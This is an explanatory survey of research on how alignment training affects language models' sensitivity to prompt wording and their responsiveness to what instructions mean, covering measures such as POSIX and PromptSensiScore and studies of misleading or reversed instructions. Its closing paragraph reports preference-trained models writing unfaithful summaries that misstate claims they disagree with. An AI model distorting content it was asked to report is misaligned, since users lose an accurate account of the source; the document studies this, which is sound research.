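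## Does alignment training make answers more or less dependent on wording?

Alignment training usually makes a model less dependent on a prompt's format, such as how the answer options are labeled, but it doesn't reliably make the model less dependent on the choice of words. On open-ended requests, some tuned models react to a paraphrase much more strongly than their base models do, at least on one widely used index. However, some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers scored the answers. Gao and colleagues found that instructions change attention more in tuned models, but they never reworded an instruction, so their finding doesn't show whether tuning changes sensitivity to wording.

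### How researchers measure wording sensitivity

The simplest way to measure sensitivity to wording is to ask a model the same questions in several wordings and calculate the standard deviation of its accuracy across them. This measures how much the test score depends on wording, but it can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly in one wording, and questions 21 to 100 correctly in another. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but 20 answers have changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

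Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare the wordings question by question. Their PromptSensiScore is the share of pairs of wordings in which one answer is right and the other wrong, averaged over the questions. If a model fails with one of 12 wordings, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, and the score for that question is 0.17. A model that always fails scores zero, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the answers are accurate. Other researchers look at the worst case. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark by Cao and colleagues on which even strong open models did much worse with the least favourable wording, which was often impossible to predict.

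Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. They take *N* wordings of a request, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub>, and record the model's response to each, y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>N</sub>. They then calculate how much the probability of each response changes when another wording replaces the one that produced it:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i) - \log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

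The sum covers every ordered pair of different wordings. Dividing by L<sub>j</sub>, the length of response y<sub>j</sub> in tokens, makes long and short responses comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all requests in a dataset.

Suppose the two wordings are "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name Australia's capital city." The model answers the first with "It is Canberra." and the second with "Canberra". The probabilities and token counts are invented.

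| Response | Tokens | Probability after "What is ..." | Probability after "Name ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Canberra." | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "Canberra" | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With natural logarithms, the first response contributes |log 0.1 − log 0.5| / 4, or 0.40, and the second |log 0.3 − log 0.6| / 2, or 0.35. The average is 0.37. Both answers are correct, so the other two measures would be zero. POSIX is designed this way so that it can also detect a model that gives a different wrong answer to every wording. But a high score may therefore reflect a change of style that no user would mind.

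### Base models and chat models on POSIX

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models with their chat versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on 5,000 open-ended requests from Alpaca. Each prompt had 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with a different template (the layout and labels around the question) and 20 paraphrased by GPT-3.5. Each cell gives the base model's score, then the chat version's.

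| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | MMLU, spelling | Alpaca, templates | Alpaca, paraphrases | Alpaca, spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.12, 0.81 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.66 | 0.15, 0.25 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.11, 1.05 | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.41 | 0.12, 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22, 1.46 | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.07, 0.11 | 0.22, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.30 | 0.18, 0.20 |
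| OLMo 7B | 1.67, 1.50 | 0.19, 0.83 | 0.20, 0.53 | 0.37, 0.19 | 0.28, 0.63 | 0.36, 0.65 |

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, three of the four chat models were less sensitive to templates than their base models. The team found that chat models tended to be more sensitive to the other changes, especially on open-ended requests. The results seem to divide slightly differently, between templates and all other changes. On the open-ended Alpaca requests, three chat models were also less sensitive to templates than their base models, and none was more sensitive. For paraphrases and spelling errors, chat models were more sensitive than their base models in 14 of 16 comparisons, though some of the differences on MMLU are tiny.

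One of the largest increases was for Llama-2 on open-ended requests, where the score for paraphrases rose from 0.25 to 0.66. Rewording a request typically changed a response's probability by a factor of about 1.3 per token in the base model and about 1.9 in the chat model.

Part of a base model's sensitivity to wording seems to come from not knowing what kind of answer the user wants. Adding one worked example from MMLU to the prompt cut Llama-2's sensitivity score for paraphrases from 0.16 to 0.035, but cut its chat version's only from 0.14 to 0.064. The chat model was therefore slightly more stable than the base model without an example but less stable with one. An example also cut Mistral's score for templates from 1.22 to 0.20, but barely helped the instruct version. This fits the view that tuning teaches a model what a question-and-answer format looks like, which an example can also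 do.

### Instruction tuning without preference training

The chat models had received both instruction tuning and preference training. To separate the two, Chatterjee and colleagues trained the Llama-2 and Mistral base models only on FLAN, which contains many multiple-choice questions and templates. This cut their sensitivity to templates on MMLU from 1.12 to 0.23 for Llama-2 and from 1.22 to 0.67 for Mistral, far below the scores of the chat versions. It also made both models more sensitive to spelling errors, so instruction tuning alone can produce much of the pattern in the table.

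The team reports that the chat versions were mostly less sensitive than the FLAN versions, except to templates on MMLU. Their figures show a second, more important exception for paraphrases of open-ended requests. On these, Llama-2's sensitivity was 0.25 as a base model, 0.27 after FLAN training and 0.66 as a chat model. Preference training may have caused the larger increase, but Meta's chat model also had different supervised training, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

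A later experiment by several of the same researchers gives clearer evidence on supervised training. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) tuned five base models, with one to eight billion parameters, on each of three datasets ranging from 1,000 to 150,000 examples. They tried 35 combinations of weights for prompt and response tokens in the training loss, including the conventional one, which counts only the response. They measured POSIX on rewordings of 5,000 Alpaca requests.

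The conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive to wording than their base models. Llama-3 8B became more sensitive after training on each of the three datasets. These models had not yet had preference training, so supervised tuning alone can increase sensitivity to wording.

The team also emphasises that conventional tuning gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of 15 pairings of model and dataset. This is weak evidence against it, because if all 35 combinations were equally good, each would come first less than once in 15 pairings on average. The comparison with the base models is better evidence, as is the finding that sensitivity fell steadily as the weight on response tokens fell. The researchers suspect that conventional tuning makes models memorise patterns of response. They also found that it lowered the probability the model assigned to the prompts, which they think could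 impair its understanding of instructions. One of the three training sets and the test requests both came from the Alpaca collection, so models trained on that set may have already seen many of the test requests.

The effect of preference training may depend on the data used. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) follows models through successive training stages and measures their sensitivity to features of a supplied text, such as how much its words overlap with the question's. SFT produced the same sensitivities in all four models. DPO then removed them in some cases and strengthened them in others, largely depending on how the preferred responses in its data differed from the rejected ones. DPO's effect on sensitivity to wording could well vary in the same way, though the features measured here are not rewordings.

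### The same model before and after training on one task

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured the same models before and after SFT on a single task, judging whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained them on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, always with the same instruction, then tested them with ten paraphrases of that instruction that had not appeared in training. The score, nDCG@10, measures how well a model ranks the passages, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score across the ten paraphrases.

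Choi ran the training with two different instructions. The first is just the question of whether the passage answers the query, and the second adds a detailed definition of relevance.

| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
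| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |

For the two smaller Qwen models, sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% after training, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. The smallest model scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on the paraphrase before training, and between 0.48 and 0.55 after training with the short instruction. The 8B model was already fairly stable, and neither of its changes is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two training instructions has a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.017. A third instruction with an explicit definition gave almost the same difference. Gemma showed a similar but unreliable difference, and Mistral showed none.

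Despite the rise for Qwen3 8B after the detailed instruction, the model's ranking improved for eight of the ten paraphrases. About half of the remaining variance comes from the shortest paraphrase, "Does the passage answer the query?", on which the model did slightly worse than before. The detailed instruction excludes passages that merely touch on the topic, so the model may have learned a stricter rule than the short paraphrase suggests.

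These results are limited evidence about alignment training for two reasons. Choi started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows the effect of further training on one task, not of the training that turns a base model into a chat model. And a model trained on a single task could become perfectly stable by ignoring its instruction, as the robot-control models with memorised movements did.

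Training on a task can also tie a model to the wording it saw. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests small models on household tasks in a text-based simulation. With the original instructions, a 7B model trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with about 82% for a general 14B model. This kind of advantage largely disappeared when the instructions were paraphrased. All the models, trained or not, had relative drops in success rate of 21% to 52%. An agent has to find the object that the instruction names, so it can't ignore the wording as safely as a model that only judges relevance.

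### Fifty models compared from the inside

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, reached the most favourable conclusion about tuning. They compared 50 open models and found that almost all the instruct and chat versions were less sensitive than their base models. Their measure concerns how combinations of words contribute to the model's score for the correct answer. For two words, the contribution of the combination is

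$$I_{\{a,b\}} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where *v* is the log-odds of the correct answer when only the words in brackets are visible. Take the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner. If the log-odds are −2 with both words masked, −1.5 with either word alone and 1 with both, the combination contributes 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 2, or 2. Neither word explains this by itself.

The researchers calculate these contributions under two templates that differ only in details such as capitals and separators. They divide the change in each contribution by its average size under the two templates. The result is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if a contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and 2 whenever it changes sign. Average scores ranged from 1.27 for the tuned Qwen2.5-72B to 1.75 for the Mistral 7B base model. Even the steadiest model looks very unstable internally, and most contributions changed considerably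 even when the answer stayed the same. The measure probably exaggerates the instability, because a contribution that is barely large enough to count under one template and disappears under the other scores close to 2.

Qin and colleagues attribute the benefit to supervised fine-tuning, but many of the released chat models they compared with base models had also had preference training. They suggest that tuned models have learned the purpose of a template and respond mainly to the question. That agrees with the POSIX results for templates, but they also report the same conclusion for paraphrased, open-ended requests, which contradicts POSIX.

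The effect of model size is also unsettled. Qin and colleagues found that larger models within a series were consistently less sensitive to wording, and Choi found the same for Qwen3 before training. On POSIX, however, OLMo 7B was more sensitive than OLMo 1B on multiple-choice questions, and Llama-2 13B was not always less sensitive than the 7B version. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, and Llama-3 70B was the least sensitive model they tested, but three Qwen1.5 chat models between 7B and 72B scored about the same. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o was more accurate than Llama-3 70B (80% against 71% on average) but also more sensitive (a PromptSensiScore of 0.15 against 0.07). On problems that were hard for Llama, it tended to fail with every wording, while GPT-4o often succeeded with some wordings and failed with others. Every open model that Zhuo and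 colleagues name is a chat or instruct version, so their results can't isolate the effect of tuning.

### Why the results disagree

Whether alignment training makes answers more or less dependent on wording depends largely on the kind of rewording. Instruction-tuning data usually contains many templates, so a model learns that capitals and separators don't matter. A paraphrase may also hint at the tone or length of answer the person wants. A tuned model gets a higher POSIX sensitivity score whether it is responding to that hint or is simply unstable.

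Task type matters for a related reason. A multiple-choice question has only a few acceptable responses, while an open-ended request has thousands, so two equally good answers to an open-ended request can begin with different words. Each answer can then be improbable under the prompt that produced the other.

Alignment training makes this problem worse for any index based on log-ratios. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how many plausible continuations a model effectively has at each step. Alignment tuning typically cuts this number by a factor of two to five, and by up to ten at the start of a response, for example from 12 to 1.2. In the Canberra example, suppose tuning concentrates probability on one style of answer for each wording. "It is Canberra." has a probability of 0.9 after the first wording and 0.02 after the second, while "Canberra" has 0.05 and 0.9. The index rises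 from 0.37 to 1.20, although the model still gives the same two correct answers. If tuning instead makes "Canberra" almost certain after both wordings, the index falls to nearly zero. Concentrated probabilities therefore exaggerate differences between wordings when the most likely responses differ, and hide them when those responses match.

This could explain much of the pattern in the POSIX table. Chatterjee and colleagues generated only 30 tokens per open-ended request, the part of the response where concentration is strongest. Qin and colleagues rescale their contributions before comparing them, so a model's overall confidence does not affect its score. This may be why they found tuned models steadier even on paraphrased requests, although they also looked at a given answer rather than the model's own.

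One result from Chatterjee and colleagues' 2025 experiment seems to count against this explanation: conventional instruction tuning left the probabilities of the example responses largely unchanged, except in Mistral. But people or other models wrote those responses, and tuning can make a model assign much more probability to its own most likely response without changing the probability it assigns to someone else's. A direct test would raise the tuned model's temperature, which flattens its probabilities, until it had as many plausible continuations as the base model, and then compare the two on POSIX.

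Zhuo and colleagues found that models were most confident on the questions they answered consistently across wordings, so confidence can also be a sign of stability. Tuning may therefore reduce the number of answers that change with wording, while making the probabilities shift more when an answer does change.

### How much of the problem comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the tests. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of fixed answer strings, or use a program that looks for an answer in one format. If a new prompt template leads the model to give the right answer in another form, the test counts it as wrong.

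The team tested seven tuned models with 12 prompt templates on six sets of questions and scored most of the answers twice, once conventionally and once with another language model as judge. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It may be a slip for 1.7.) The ranking of four open models also became much more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On harder science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

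In mathematics, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's, so the judge wasn't essential. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports the argument by rewording the answer options instead of the question. It shows that results on tests that rely on the likelihood of one fixed answer text depend on how that text is phrased.

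Choi found that the scoring method changed the result even when the model had no trouble with the answer format. On a shopping task, Qwen3 8B produced a valid label 99.8% of the time. When Choi scored its written answers, sensitivity rose after training from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed the same. These changes are very small and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them, but they are a reason not to compare figures from different scoring methods.

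The best evidence that sensitivity to wording is not purely an artefact comes from Hua and colleagues' own paper. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates, and 73% of the questions had the same result every time, always right or always wrong. The share was 88% for short factual questions, 68% for mathematics and 52% for the hardest science questions. The team takes these figures as support for its view, but for about one question in four, the choice of template changed whether the answer was correct. Average accuracy stays steady because the gains and losses cancel out, as in the example of the 100 questions. Stable averages are reassuring for someone who compares models, but less so for a user who asks a question once.

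Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a possible internal cause. They approximate the change in a token's log-probability between two prompts with the same meaning, and show that it can't exceed

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

Here Δ*h* is the difference between the model's internal representations of the two prompts, and the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in those representations. In the language models, all of them small, the representations of equivalent prompts moved apart during processing, whereas an image classifier brings pictures of the same kind closer together. In Llama-3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones.

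This is evidence that small models process equivalent prompts differently. It is weaker evidence of how often their answers change, because a high upper limit allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one. Representations also tend to get longer in later layers, which would increase the distance between them even if their directions stayed the same. When the researchers forced the two representations to be equal at one layer, sensitivity fell. That supports their account, though a fall was to be expected.

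### How large the effect is in stronger models

On questions with clear answers, changing the surrounding instructions now makes little difference to the accuracy of strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models scored 97% to 99% on questions from the US law school admission test, whether they had no extra prompt, an expert role or a fixed answer format. On 1,037 practice questions, none of eight models showed a significant overall difference between these three conditions. The only exception within a section was that a structured prompt slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on logical reasoning. However, a model that answers 98% of questions correctly has little room to vary, and the researchers changed only the instructions, not the wording of the questions.

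Rewording the question itself has a larger effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares nine models' accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and on paraphrases of them. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, and Llama-3 8B's from 77.8% to 71.4%. All nine models lost between 3 and 6 points, and the weakest, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost about as much as GPT-4.1. Some of the paraphrases probably altered the problems or made them harder to follow, since otherwise some models should have gained and the stronger ones should have lost less. The models differed more in how often they gave different numerical answers to different paraphrases, which was about 3% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 13% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for the weakest model.

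Typing and layout errors can still do more damage to open models. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3 70B on programming and school mathematics problems altered with a mixture of typing errors, odd spacing, split words and paraphrases. In three of the four combinations of model and test, performance fell by 21 to 24 points, and in the fourth it rose slightly. Scores on the unaltered problems were only 37% to 65%, which is low for models of this size, so strict scoring may explain some of the loss. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5's answers more robust on most of the tests, but not all.

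Open-ended requests are harder to judge. Zhuo and colleagues found that rewording easy ones hardly changed the scores GPT-4 gave to five chat models' responses, but rewording difficult ones changed the scores by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, replacing Llama-3 8B with the 70B model changed the score by 0.275. Some of the change from rewording is probably noise in GPT-4's judgements, which would also affect the scores of two different answers to an identical request. These models date from 2024, and the tests of newer ones mostly use questions with a single correct answer, where wording matters least.

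## Do models respond to what an instruction means?

Large recent models usually respond to what an instruction means, but small ones often do the usual task instead. In a July 2026 test with multiple-choice and sentiment questions, the smallest model still gave the usual answer about nine times in ten when the instruction called for a different one, compared with about one time in thirty for the largest. It is much less clear whether alignment training is the cause, because few experiments compare a base model with its aligned version. The existing comparisons give mixed results, and preference training sometimes makes a model worse at following a plain instruction.

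### One item, four instructions

To test whether a model uses an instruction or merely reacts to the extra words, experimenters keep the text the same and change only what the model must do with it. Many of these experiments use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) uses a passage explaining that male rabbits are called bucks and female rabbits are called does. It then gives the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck", which doesn't follow from the passage. The table pairs this item with four instructions, the first three adapted from the paper's experiment.

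| Type | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Does the passage imply this sentence? | No |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | None given ("no" if the reader assumes NLI) |
| Misleading | Do the passage and the sentence share a lot of words? | Yes |
| Reversed | Answer "no" if the sentence follows and "yes" if it doesn't. | Yes |

"Misleading" is the researchers' label for a clear instruction to do some other task. It misleads only a reader who is expected to do NLI anyway. The possible patterns of answers, in the same order, would suggest different things about a model:

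| Answers | What they would suggest |
|---|---|
| No, no, yes, yes | The model does what each instruction asks and assumes the obvious task when there is none |
| No, no, no, no | The model does NLI whatever the instruction |
| No, no, yes, no | The model can switch tasks but doesn't apply an unusual rule for answering |
| No, yes, yes, yes | Any unexpected wording changes the answer, whatever it means |
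| Yes, yes, yes, yes | The model favours "yes" or can't do the task |

One item is weak evidence, because four random yes-or-no answers would match the ideal pattern one time in 16. The experimenter needs many items, including some with the opposite answers. The two tasks must also have different correct answers for the same item. If the misleading instruction were to judge whether the passage was about cars, "no" would be correct for both tasks, and a model that ignored the instruction would appear to follow it.

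### Learning from bad instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for NLI and tested models with between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. They trained most of the models on 4 to 256 labelled examples, each formatted with one of the templates. For GPT-3, the largest model, they put 16 examples in the prompt instead.

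Models learned as fast from irrelevant templates, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, as from good instructions. The effect of misleading templates varied by model. Some models learned more slowly when the template asked about sentiment or sports news, and others did when it asked for a related task such as spotting paraphrases. GPT-3 showed no practical difference. Templates with any text generally worked much better than joining the two sentences with nothing in between, so the models weren't ignoring the extra words.

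The answer words mattered more than the instruction. When "no" stood for "it follows" and "yes" for "it doesn't", the median accuracy of ALBERT, the smallest model, was 22 points lower after 32 examples. T0, an instruction-tuned model, learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a good one with "cat" and "dog". Unlike the reversed instruction in the table above, these templates didn't state that the words had changed their meaning. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) used instructions that did. It reports that larger tuned models generally did better when the instruction assigned natural or neutral labels, but that their performance diverged widely when the labels went against their ordinary meaning.

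It is hard to judge whether a model understands an instruction when it has also seen labelled examples. If 32 examples in a row are labelled by whether the sentence follows, a sensible reader will conclude that the question about grammar above them is a mistake. Results without examples are better evidence. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper NLI instructions. If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical. Even so, T0++ was the only model whose scores differed significantly between good instructions and every kind of bad one.

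### What people do with the same instructions

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with both irrelevant and misleading instructions. Webson and colleagues tested this assumption on 504 people recruited online, after excluding 93 who answered too fast. Each person saw one test item, followed by four control items, so nobody could work out the task from practice. The items were easy, and when the instruction was misleading, the task it described and the intended task always had opposite answers.

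People ignored the irrelevant instructions and followed the misleading ones. They scored 79% on NLI when a remark about the inflections of Middle English separated the two sentences. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, both scored 83%, while GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 67%. Webson and Pavlick had written that it was "difficult to imagine a human scoring 72%" with the same remark, although their items were harder.

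People and most of the models responded differently to the misleading instructions. When the instruction asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0% on NLI because they answered the question they were asked. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Across all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 was the most like people, but its results varied a great deal from one instruction to the next. Each instruction had only five items, so a single answer changes a model's score by 20 points.

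A human-like model should therefore do the obvious task after an irrelevant sentence and change tasks after a misleading instruction. The models' good performance with irrelevant prompts fits this pattern, but their high NLI scores with misleading prompts are evidence that they don't respond to instructions as people do.

Examples make people behave more like the models. In a small pilot, each student answered 32 items under a single instruction, and some were told after each answer whether it was the correct NLI answer. One participant given the paraphrasing instruction soon worked out that the task was to judge whether the second text followed from the first. One participant told to judge grammar also worked this out, but another stayed confused. Without feedback, some participants took "grammatically correct" to include whether the passage supported the sentence, because otherwise nearly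 every answer would have been "yes".

### When an empty sentence helps

A model can also do better with a prompt that adds no information. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that models will do better on tasks and wordings that are common in internet text, because they learn by predicting it. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Both models did much better when the prompt first mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, which points to a familiar task. But both also improved significantly when the added sentence was "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input."

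The sentence is fluent and adds no information to the prompt. Ren and colleagues' brain study lacked this kind of control, and the sentence's effect here makes it more plausible that their small gain didn't come from the request.

GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication also depended on how the numbers were written. It multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, 35% in capitalized words and 17% in words with alternating capitals.

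McCoy and colleagues also changed the task itself, replacing a common version with an equally simple but rare one. GPT-4 translated English into the usual form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare form with 23%. In another example, GPT-4 was told to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, and it answered 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2, and the familiar temperature conversion would have given 622.4, so the model apparently responded to the new instruction but made an arithmetic error. A low score on an unusual request can therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than a failure to notice that the instruction had changed. Only the content of the wrong answers shows whether the model did the usual task instead.

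In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did substantially better but still performed best on common tasks and on problems with likely answers. It also used fewer reasoning tokens on them.

### Doing the usual task instead of the requested one

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) separate skill at a task from instruction following by asking each question with a standard and a non-standard instruction. They tested five tuned Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on nine datasets. The standard instructions were to choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question, classify a text as positive or negative, or solve an arithmetic problem. The corresponding non-standard instructions were to choose an incorrect option, give the opposite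 sentiment, or return twice the answer. Each instruction came in three wordings.

Their failure rate measures how often a model gives the same answer when told to do something else, counting only questions it gets right under the standard instruction. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and repeats the correct answer on 20 of those 80 when told to choose a wrong option, its failure rate is 25%.

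The table averages the failure rates over the three multiple-choice sets and the three sentiment sets. For arithmetic, it shows one set, MultiArith.

| Model size | Multiple choice | Sentiment | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 82% | 96% | 61% |
| 2B | 91% | 89% | 22% |
| 4B | 49% | 33% | 20% |
| 9B | 20% | 42% | 5% |
| 27B | 2% | 5% | 18% |

The small models could do some of the tasks. The 0.8B model classified 93% of the financial news sentences correctly, but when told to reverse the label, it still gave the correct label for nearly all of them. Larger models followed the instructions much better, but not on every task. When told to double the answers to MultiArith problems, the 27B model gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9B model did.

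In the middle of the range, obedience depended heavily on wording. For the 9B model on financial news, the average failure rate was 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A standard deviation that large means the highest and lowest rates were at least 82 points apart, so the model reversed most of its answers under one wording and very few under another. A model can therefore be sensitive to what an instruction means and still need it worded in a particular way. At 27B, the standard deviation was about one point.

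The arithmetic figures are hard to interpret because the failure rate counts only returns to the usual answer. A model that gives any other number avoids a failure, whether or not it doubled anything. The 2B model solved only about 6% of the 180 MultiArith problems under the standard instruction, so its 22% is based on roughly 11 problems per wording. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All five had been through alignment training, so the study shows the effect of size within one family but not the effect of that training.

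People also tend to give the habitual answer, but much less than models do. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models a text version of the Stroop task, which involves naming the colour of a word and ignoring its meaning. When the word matched its colour, models were right 93% of the time and people 98%. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell to 56% for models and 93% for people. Models gave the word itself as the answer in 38% of the conflicting cases, compared with 4% for people. The difference was much smaller for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

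### Larger and newer models

Some fairly large models have trouble with instructions that seem trivial. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with a small change to the answer, such as printing it in capitals, writing it backwards or adding one to it. GPT-4o gave the letter of the correct option 81% of the time, but its accuracy fell by an average of 29 points with the altered instructions. Llama-3.1 405B fell by 34 points, from 83%. Strict scoring probably explains part of these drops, as does the difficulty of the tasks themselves. Writing text backwards, for example, is hard for a model that processes text in tokens.

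Part of the test used instructions that didn't apply to the question. For example, an instruction to add one to the answer only if it is a number should make a question with a verbal answer no harder. Performance still dropped by a further 5% to 30%, so the models were too sensitive to an instruction whose meaning called for no change.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and three Chinese universities, contains 1,012 requests that go against the habits of a chat model, such as writing code without comments or including deliberate errors. On English requests for deliberately incorrect answers, strong models' scores varied widely. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94%, Claude 4 Opus with reasoning 90%, GPT-5 75%, GPT-4.1 31% and DeepSeek-V3.1 0%. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 58% in the version trained to reason before answering and 22% in the ordinary instruct version.

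Reasoning didn't help with every kind of request. When the task was to correct a faulty question, the same reasoning version scored 6% and the instruct version scored 35%. *Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to supervised fine-tuning, which teaches models a standard way of responding. That may be right, but every model it names had been through alignment training, so the results can't show where the habits came from without base models for comparison.

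Frontier agents still break some instructions. In *MultiVerse* (2026), annotators took tasks that a reference model could solve and added instructions about how to behave during them. The most common violations concerned what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow, though GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about clarification and assumptions. These results don't describe everyday use, because in part of the test the annotators kept adding instructions until the reference model failed.

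### Does alignment training raise sensitivity to meaning?

Alignment training must make models more responsive to what an instruction means at the most basic level, since a base model may answer a request for a story with more requests. Direct comparisons of models with and without this training have produced conflicting results on whether it helps beyond that.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models sums with two answer options, both wrong, and told them to respond only with A or B. In one condition, the prompt added that the correct answer might not be among the options, and in another it told the model to choose one regardless. The team scored how often a model gave the true answer or pointed out that neither option was right, and treated a high score as good judgement in every condition. The same scores also show how much each model responds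 to the change in instructions, since a model that follows them should score high in the first condition and low in the second.

| Model | Warned that the answer may be missing | Told to choose anyway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, preference-trained | 53% | 16% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49% | 33.6% | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | 1.8% | 0% | 1.8 |
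| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 90.9% | 80% | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, aligned | 88.2% | 55.5% | 32.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 94.5% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, SFT only | 30% | 42.5% | −12.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, preference-trained | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Alignment training made two of the four models much more responsive to the instruction and the other two less responsive. The base models mostly rejected the options whatever the prompt said, possibly because they just worked out the sum. The aligned Qwen2.5-7B almost always chose an option, even after the warning. Among commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the instructions almost perfectly, rejecting the options 99% of the time after the warning and 0% of the time when told to choose. GPT-4o rejected them less than 1% of the time in both conditions.

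The earlier results for T0, an instruction-tuned version of T5, are also mixed. After 16 examples, the 11B version of T5 did significantly better with good instructions than with either kind of misleading instruction, while T0 showed a significant difference for only one kind. Webson and Pavlick describe T0 as somewhat "too robust". Instruction tuning had made it more accurate and steadier across prompts, but it was steadier partly because it responded less to what the prompts meant.

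Preference training can also make a model worse at following an instruction when the content includes a claim the model rejects. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026, *Emergent Unfaithfulness*) gave models the same instruction to summarise a document, but changed the document's central claim from one that models accept to one that they reject. A faithful summary reports the claim in both cases. For Tülu 3 8B, the share of faithful summaries was 6 percentage points lower for rejected claims than for accepted ones after SFT, and 26 points lower after DPO. For the 70B version, the gap grew from 4 to 31 points.

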